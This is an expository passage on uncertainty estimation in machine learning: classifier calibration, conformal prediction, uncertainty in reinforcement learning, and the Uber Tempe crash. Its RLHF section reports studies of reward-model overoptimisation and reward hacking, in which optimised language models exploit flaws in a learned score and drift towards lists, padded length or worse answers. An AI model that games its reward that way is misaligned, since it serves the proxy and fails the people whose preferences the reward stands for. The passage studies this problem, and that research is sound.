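|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Medium confidence | 300 | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 2.4 |
| High confidence | 500 | 97% | 87% | 10 points | 5.0 |

The expected calibration error is 8.4%. The network is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two, and both kinds of gap add to the total. With all 1,000 photographs in a single bin, the gaps would partly cancel and the error would be 6.4%.

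### Overconfidence and a one-number correction

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that this no longer held. They trained networks to classify photographs and documents, held back some examples for correcting the probabilities, and measured calibration error on others, using 15 bins. Before correction, most networks had an error between 4% and 10%.

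The contrast between old and new designs was clearest on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its calibration error was 16.53%.

Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider. It was also worse with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown what caused the problem, but one of their training runs suggests how it arose. Late in the run, the network's error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on them got worse. A developer who kept the version with the fewest errors in that run would also have kept worse, more overconfident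 probabilities.

The correction was remarkably simple. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

This temperature acts on the outputs of one network, unlike the temperature in the cold-posterior experiments, which acted on a distribution over weights. For the squirrel, it has the following effect.

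| Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Marmot | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The developer leaves the weights alone and picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-back examples, which takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible corrections usually did no better on photographs. One of them, which fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single T, overfitted the held-back examples and raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction for a trained network.

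Dividing by T never changes the order of the labels, so it doesn't affect accuracy or improve a model's place on a leaderboard. It also takes almost no computation. Computation was a serious obstacle for Bayesian networks, but it can't explain why developers left out better probabilities here, at least for pictures like those in the training set.

### Newer networks

Guo and colleagues' finding is now partly out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both highly accurate and well calibrated. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters in ResNets. They remained the best after temperature scaling.

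It isn't clear why calibration improved. Within most families, the larger networks were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, so size doesn't explain the improvement. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet design that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures, and after temperature scaling the calibration error was between 1.8% and 1.9% for all of them. They suspect the architecture is responsible, but call this speculation.

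Minderer and colleagues also give some support to developers who choose by accuracy alone. They considered a system that can abstain for a fixed penalty, and compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with a calibration error 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of cases, and the same held in the other network families they studied. This is a fair argument for choosing by accuracy when every mistake carries the same penalty, but they acknowledge that real penalties are more complicated. A car that must brake at a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian is an extreme example.

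These comparisons also depend on how researchers bin the predictions. Narrow bins contain few examples, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. This distortion is smaller for more accurate networks. Minderer and colleagues found that in one group of ResNets, the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

### Confidence far from the training data

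All of these figures come from pictures that resemble the training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common kind of network gives one label a probability close to 1 when an input is extreme enough.

A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into an unbounded region, where it stays. There, the logits change at constant rates, which are almost never all equal, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit.

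Suppose there are two labels and the gap between their logits equals the multiplier. The top label's probability is 73% at a multiplier of 1, 99.3% at 5, and 99.995% at 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, so the probability reaches 99.995% at a multiplier of 20 instead. No fixed temperature or abstention threshold stops the probability from approaching 100% as the multiplier grows.

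The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested real networks. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and lorries, averaged 95% confidence on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. It averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82% on blurred random noise. They also multiplied random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network's confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

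They reduced some of this overconfidence through training. They added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers on them and on versions altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Average confidence fell to 10%, the minimum possible, on noise and to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of object, it stayed at 76%. The training worked best on inputs that looked least like the original photographs, but a deployed classifier will probably receive other inputs more often.

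### Gradual shift

A deployed classifier is more likely to meet a dirty lens or bad weather than random noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods for estimating uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks, on data that they degraded step by step. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to photographs at five levels of severity. For a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the input categories with random ones.

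| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.2% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |

The figures are calibration errors across the degraded versions of each dataset, so the upper quartile shows how a method performs on the harder versions. Temperature scaling worked well on clean photographs but lost much of its advantage as the corruption increased. The developer chooses T so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on clean data, and when accuracy falls, the same T leaves the confidence too high. On the advertisements, temperature scaling did more harm than good. Ensembles were the most robust overall but took ten times the computation. Ovadia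 and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues, however, found that the architectures best calibrated on clean photographs were also the best calibrated on several shifted collections, and that the calibration of the newest ones worsened slowly. The results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared different methods applied to similar networks, while Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures. A developer can reasonably expect a recent architecture to be better calibrated on blurred images than an older one.

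But in Minderer and colleagues' shifted image collections, the correct label was always among the options. The evidence is less encouraging when it isn't. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested four deep-learning methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, on artificial data with two classes. All four were reasonably well calibrated near the training data, but farther away, none gave uncertainty estimates that consistently reflected the lack of data. The study used only three datasets, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

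### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network's probabilities as they are and returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version.

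1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, for example 10%.
2. Set aside n labelled photographs that the network did not see in training.
3. Give each one a score of 1 minus the softmax probability of its correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
4. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new photograph, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

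Suppose a classifier gives the correct labels of nine photographs probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.41 and 0.20. The scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.59 and 0.80. For α = 10%, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.80, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

| New photograph | Squirrel | Marmot | Fox | Set returned |
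|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Squirrel |
| Partly hidden | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | Squirrel, marmot |
| Very dark | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | Squirrel, marmot, fox |

The guarantee assumes that the nine photographs and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the ten is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new photograph therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of having the highest score. The set misses the correct label only in that case, so it contains the label at least 90% of the time. In practice, developers use more photographs; Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500. With 500, q is the 451st score and the coverage is between 90% and 90.2%.

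If the network is bad, the sets must be large to meet the guarantee. If the scores were random, the set would be a random selection of labels, big enough to include the right one 90% of the time but useless. The 90% is also an average over all photographs, so coverage of 95% on the easy four-fifths and 70% on the hard fifth satisfies the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple version tends to fall short on difficult groups. They describe an alternative score intended to correct this, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one.

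Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability, so the basic guarantee no longer applies. If a dirty lens lowers the correct label's probability below 0.20 in a third of new photographs, the sets contain the right label only two-thirds of the time, while the user still believes they contain it 90% of the time. If the right label isn't on the classifier's list of labels, no set can contain it. Angelopoulos and Bates cover extensions for some kinds of shift.

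A prediction set can also leave out the label that matters most. In the earlier driving example, a cut-off of 0.20 would exclude "person", which had a probability of only 0.05, and the car would drive on. When some mistakes are much worse than others, developers need a related method that controls the expected loss instead of the share of sets that omit the true label.

### Thresholds in products

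Developers can fairly object that products do use confidence, as a threshold. A photo app might attach a label only if its softmax probability exceeds 90%, and otherwise leave the picture untagged. This is a simple form of abstention, and Rabanser uses the term "selection function" for the step that decides whether to abstain. Because the probability changes what the app does, the answer to the fourth question is at least partly yes.

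A threshold can work without calibrated probabilities. The developer can raise it on test photographs until, say, 99% of the accepted labels are right, which requires only that wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. But the threshold is specific to one network and one kind of data. The same squirrel photograph passes a 90% threshold at T = 1 and fails it at T = 2.

Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. The software may also pass a label that meets the threshold to its next component without the probability, as in the driving example.

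### Passing uncertainty to the module that decides

Outside image classification, researchers at MIT and Google built a data-centre system in which the predictor does pass its uncertainty to the module that makes the decision. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the module uses a conventional rule instead of the network's prediction. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues presented the design in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* at the MLSys conference in 2026.

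In one test, Gohil and colleagues used Sinan, a system that decides how many processors to give each part of an online service. Its neural network predicts how slowly the service will respond and how likely the service is to miss its speed target. New hardware, updated software or a change in the number of users can make these predictions wrong. The researchers ran a social-network application on seven machines and added a fallback called AutoScale, which allocates processors according to how busy they are. AutoScale took over when the uncertainty exceeded 15% of the prediction, or about 10 milliseconds.

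They tried three ways to estimate the uncertainty: a Bayesian neural network, conformal prediction, and a measure of how far the input lay from the training data. With each, the service missed its speed target less often than with Sinan alone. The Bayesian network and conformal prediction also used fewer processors, while the distance measure used about as many. The best choice depended on how much time the system had.

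| Task | Time available | Can the network change? | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning server capacity | Hours | Yes | Bayesian network |
| Allocating processors | Milliseconds | No | Conformal prediction |
| Routing requests to storage | Microseconds | No | Distance from the training data |

Here the uncertainty reaches the next stage and changes its decision, so the design does well on the third and fourth questions. It also had two advantages that many image classifiers lack: its threshold was in milliseconds, so an engineer could judge what was acceptable, and a decent rule was available to take over. Gohil and colleagues point out that such rules do not deteriorate on unfamiliar data the way a network does. There is no comparable rule for recognising a squirrel, so an uncertain image classifier usually has to hand the picture to a person or give no answer.

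Uncertainty is harder to track through longer chains of software. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends measuring it at the sensors, at the model's output and at the final decision. The paper reports that this works well enough in simple systems, but that in complex ones engineers had no principled and general way to carry errors and uncertainty from one component to the next.

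### How common is it?

Nobody appears to have counted how many deployed classifiers estimate uncertainty, let alone how many pass it on or act on it. The available evidence is indirect. Minderer and colleagues observe that researchers have put less effort into calibration than into accuracy, but their observation doesn't cover deployed products.

Developers can use existing software to estimate uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates note that PyTorch, a popular programming library, has a built-in loss for training a network to output a mean and a variance, and they call the technique very common. Temperature scaling takes a few lines of code. Neither fact shows how many companies use these methods, or whether their systems keep the resulting numbers until a decision is made.

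The view that deployed systems rarely represent uncertainty therefore rests on individual cases and the impressions of people in the field. Simple confidence thresholds may be more common than this view implies, because they are easy to add and hard to detect from outside. If a photo app leaves a picture untagged, the user can't tell whether the network's confidence was too low or the app never processed the picture.

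## Learned rewards and values: agents that maximise a single estimate

An image classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Systems that act, such as game-playing programs, often choose the action with the highest estimated value. That estimate is usually a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the return. The return is the total reward from the current step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

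### Why games were forgiving

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called DQN on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network took in the last four screen images and produced one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the return from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. Training moved the estimate towards a target:

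target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the return from taking action a′ there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Training minimised the squared difference between target and estimate, so the network learned to estimate the average return but not the spread around it. DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human on three.

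*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which also reduces each position to one number, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. After training against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none.

Neither network measured its own uncertainty, which rarely mattered in these games. The reward was the score or the result, and the rules never changed. Mistakes wasted only computing time. If DQN overestimated an action, it took the action, scored less than predicted and lowered the estimate. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate practice games, in which poor play did no harm.

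Lacking a measure of ignorance did cause trouble in games with rare rewards. DQN explored by choosing actions at random, at first every time and later 10% of the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches a reward, so Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started the agent from points that human players had reached. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a 2020 paper finally reported success across 57 Atari games. AlphaZero had a partial substitute for a measure of ignorance, because its search favoured moves it had examined only a few times. But the number of times a move has been examined doesn't show how far off the network's estimate for a position may be.

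### Spread of returns and lack of knowledge

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns from an action instead of the average. If an action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, an ordinary value network learns 5, while a distributional one learns a 50% chance of each. Knowing this spread, which is aleatoric uncertainty, helps an agent that should avoid gambles. But the predicted distribution for an action the agent has never tried is as much a guess as a single number would be.

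*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduces Bootstrapped DQN as an attempt to represent epistemic uncertainty. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains, the network has several outputs, or heads, each with its own estimate of every action's value. The heads start from different random weights and learn from different random selections of the agent's experience. Once the agent has tried the action that gives a reward of 0 or 10 enough times, every head should estimate its value at about 5. For an untried action, their estimates might be −2, 3 and 9.

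The agent picks one head at random at the start of each game and follows it to the end, so a head that overvalues an unexplored room can lead the agent all the way there. Random play, by contrast, finds a reward that lies 20 correct moves away, with two choices at each, about once in a million attempts. Osband and colleagues report faster learning and higher total scores on most Atari games. Disagreement between heads makes their agent explore more. That suits a game that can be restarted, but an agent near a staircase would have reason to stop if its heads disagreed about the next step.

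### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, all worth exactly 0. It estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5 on average. The agent picks that action, expects about 2.5 and gets 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, and it grows with the number of options.

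| Number of actions, all worth 0 | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

An agent can correct for this if it has a measure of how noisy its estimates are. If the true values have mean 0 and variance V, and the errors have variance N, the expected true value of an action is its estimate multiplied by V / (V + N). When every action has a true value of 0, V is 0, and so is every corrected estimate.

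If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change its choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Action A has an estimate of 3, with an error of standard deviation 2, and action B has an estimate of 2, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The corrected values are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for A and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice, but an agent that has only the uncorrected estimates picks A.

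The maximum in DQN's target causes the same problem during training, but the game's true scores keep correcting the estimates. When the reward itself is an estimate, this correction disappears.

### Scores fitted to human comparisons

No console computes how helpful an answer is. Developers of chatbots therefore often train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and use its score as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

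P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The formula is a softmax with two options, and training uses maximum likelihood, as it does for a classifier. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predictions.

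The predicted probability can represent disagreement between people, which is common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 60% to 75%. But a reward model can give an answer a score of 1.2 whether it was trained on a thousand similar answers or none, and the score doesn't show which.

Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself to produce higher-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original probabilities of its answers.

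### What happens when the score is the target

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise such a score before the answers get worse. They could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold model", in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

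As optimisation continued, the proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives the following.

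| Answers sampled, about | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

In this example, sampling 22,000 answers is no better than sampling six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score (0.23) was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the one with the highest proxy score (0.90) was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The curve is an average, and single prompts can differ from it. Among 30,000 answers to this riddle, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

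Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

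Random error can't explain why the gold score falls. Under the correction formula for the optimiser's curse, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, though the gain is smaller than it appears. For true quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens outside the training data. If longer answers were better in every training pair, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping. Optimisation therefore leads the language model to answers for which the reward model has the least evidence, and the score doesn't show this.

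Because the gold model was itself a network, the experiment leaves out errors that people may introduce by choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

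Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of human data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles ln M, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Developers can use it to match the amount of optimisation to the amount of comparison data, but it sets the same optimisation limit for all answers, whether or not they are familiar to the reward model.

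### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble can distinguish between answers because its members' scores may differ on the strange ones. For example, five reward models might give answer A scores of 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and −1.0, and answer B scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0.

| Rule for combining the scores | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.16 | 2.00 | A |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | 1.90 | B |
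| Mean minus half the variance | 0.91 | 2.00 | B |

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, using ensembles of five and, in some runs, deliberately making 25% of the labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean over-optimised on the noisy labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and it noticeably reduced performance.

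Eisenstein and colleagues were less encouraged. They trained reward models on human comparisons or labels of factual accuracy instead of a gold model's choices. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models by running pretraining (the initial training on general text) five times and fine-tuning each resulting model five separate times. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

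Ensembles worked better when their reward models differed in pretraining. On Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by such an ensemble above the unoptimised language model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the reward models differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The members of an ensemble could still all make the same mistake, and a penalty for disagreement would then have no effect because they would agree. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half its answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. These results are probably a better guide to practice than experiments with a gold model, because the reward models learned from real annotations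 and a gold model may encode simpler preferences than people have.

Training a more diverse ensemble takes more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one that has three output heads, and got similar gold scores with less training. But heads on a single network share all of its pretraining, so the ensembles that take the least compute are likely to be the ones that miss shared errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says ensembles take too much compute to be practical in the continuing training of large language models. It instead uses a form of conformal prediction to estimate the uncertainty of each score, and feeds that estimate into the policy's training.

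Other recent work tidies up the theory. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual rules from a single formula, in which E is the average over plausible scores r and a smaller β means more caution:

cautious score = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). For answer A with β = 1, the full formula gives 0.53 and the approximation gives 0.91, because the approximation understates the effect of one very low score.

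*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents in which an agent exploited a flawed reward, but in simple grid worlds, which are much simpler than a chatbot's setting. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, an online survey, argues that a search for high-scoring outputs can also find ones with misleadingly low uncertainty, especially when the score and the uncertainty estimate come from the same network output. It recommends testing how easily such a search defeats each method.

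### The stated reward as evidence

Hand-written rewards also go wrong when the designer forgets something. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight in. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward as evidence about what its designer wants.

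They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The constant β, unrelated to the earlier ones, represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. Since the training map has no lava, a reward that penalises lava heavily produces the same behaviour there as one that doesn't, so the robot stays uncertain about lava while learning that dirt is better than grass.

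The agent must then plan with that uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, and the long route takes 8 steps. The lava's true reward is −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability.

| Way of planning | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the possible rewards | −4 | −8 |
| Worst possible reward | −14 | −8 |

Averaging sends the robot through the lava, because the three values average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior. If the −10 were −1,000, the robot would take the long route even with averaging. Worst-case planning is useful when designers can't say how bad something unforeseen might be, but the sample must still include a reward that penalises it.

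In the simplest grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 measurements for each cell and no lava detector. It still did well when the designer had based the reward directly on those measurements, but it did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

One objection is that this makes the robot too cautious, since it would take the long way round even if the unknown cell held a pot of gold. The robot's choice also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. If that outcome is staying put, under every possible reward, the robot stays put unless moving looks better under all of them, which is safe in a corridor but not in the middle of a road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the solution is for the robot to ask its designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*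 (2018) collects more evidence beforehand by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining them.

The other main objection is that inferring the true reward takes too much computation. It requires solving a planning problem for each of many candidate rewards, to work out what behaviour that reward would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used small maps and rewards that were simple weighted sums, and they acknowledge that the method will fail if none of the candidates is close to the true reward. For a chatbot, each planning problem would be replaced by a full training run, which would require far too much computation to be practical.

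### Where the uncertainty stops

For an ordinary reward model, the answer to the first of the four questions is partly yes. Its scores imply a probability that people will prefer one response to another, but the model does not represent uncertainty about that probability. Developers train the model on that probability, but the policy's training uses only the score, so the answer to the third question is no. The KL penalty changes how the policy behaves, but it penalises a move towards well-understood responses as heavily as an equally large move towards strange ones.

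Inverse reward design and ensembles with a penalty for disagreement both let uncertainty affect which action the agent chooses, but only the uncertainty they represent. Neither is standard. Hahami and colleagues still describe ordinary reward models in 2026 as having no principled notion of uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for adding one, describes itself as a first step.

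## Self-driving cars: the Tempe crash and Tesla's visibility warnings

Self-driving software usually has a prediction module in addition to the perception and planning modules from the earlier driving example. The prediction module predicts where each labelled object will go, so that the planning module can choose a path that avoids them all.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*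 (2019), traces what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

### How the label set the path

The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then generated possible paths for the object based on the usual goal of that kind of object and on the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it.

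The software generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian.

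Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Without earlier positions it could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
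| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Along the left lane, or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound, plan to slow gradually |

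The pedestrian was walking across the road from left to right the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would continue. Each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software could use her recent movement, but it also assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. The car slowed slightly during this time, but only because it was approaching a planned turn.

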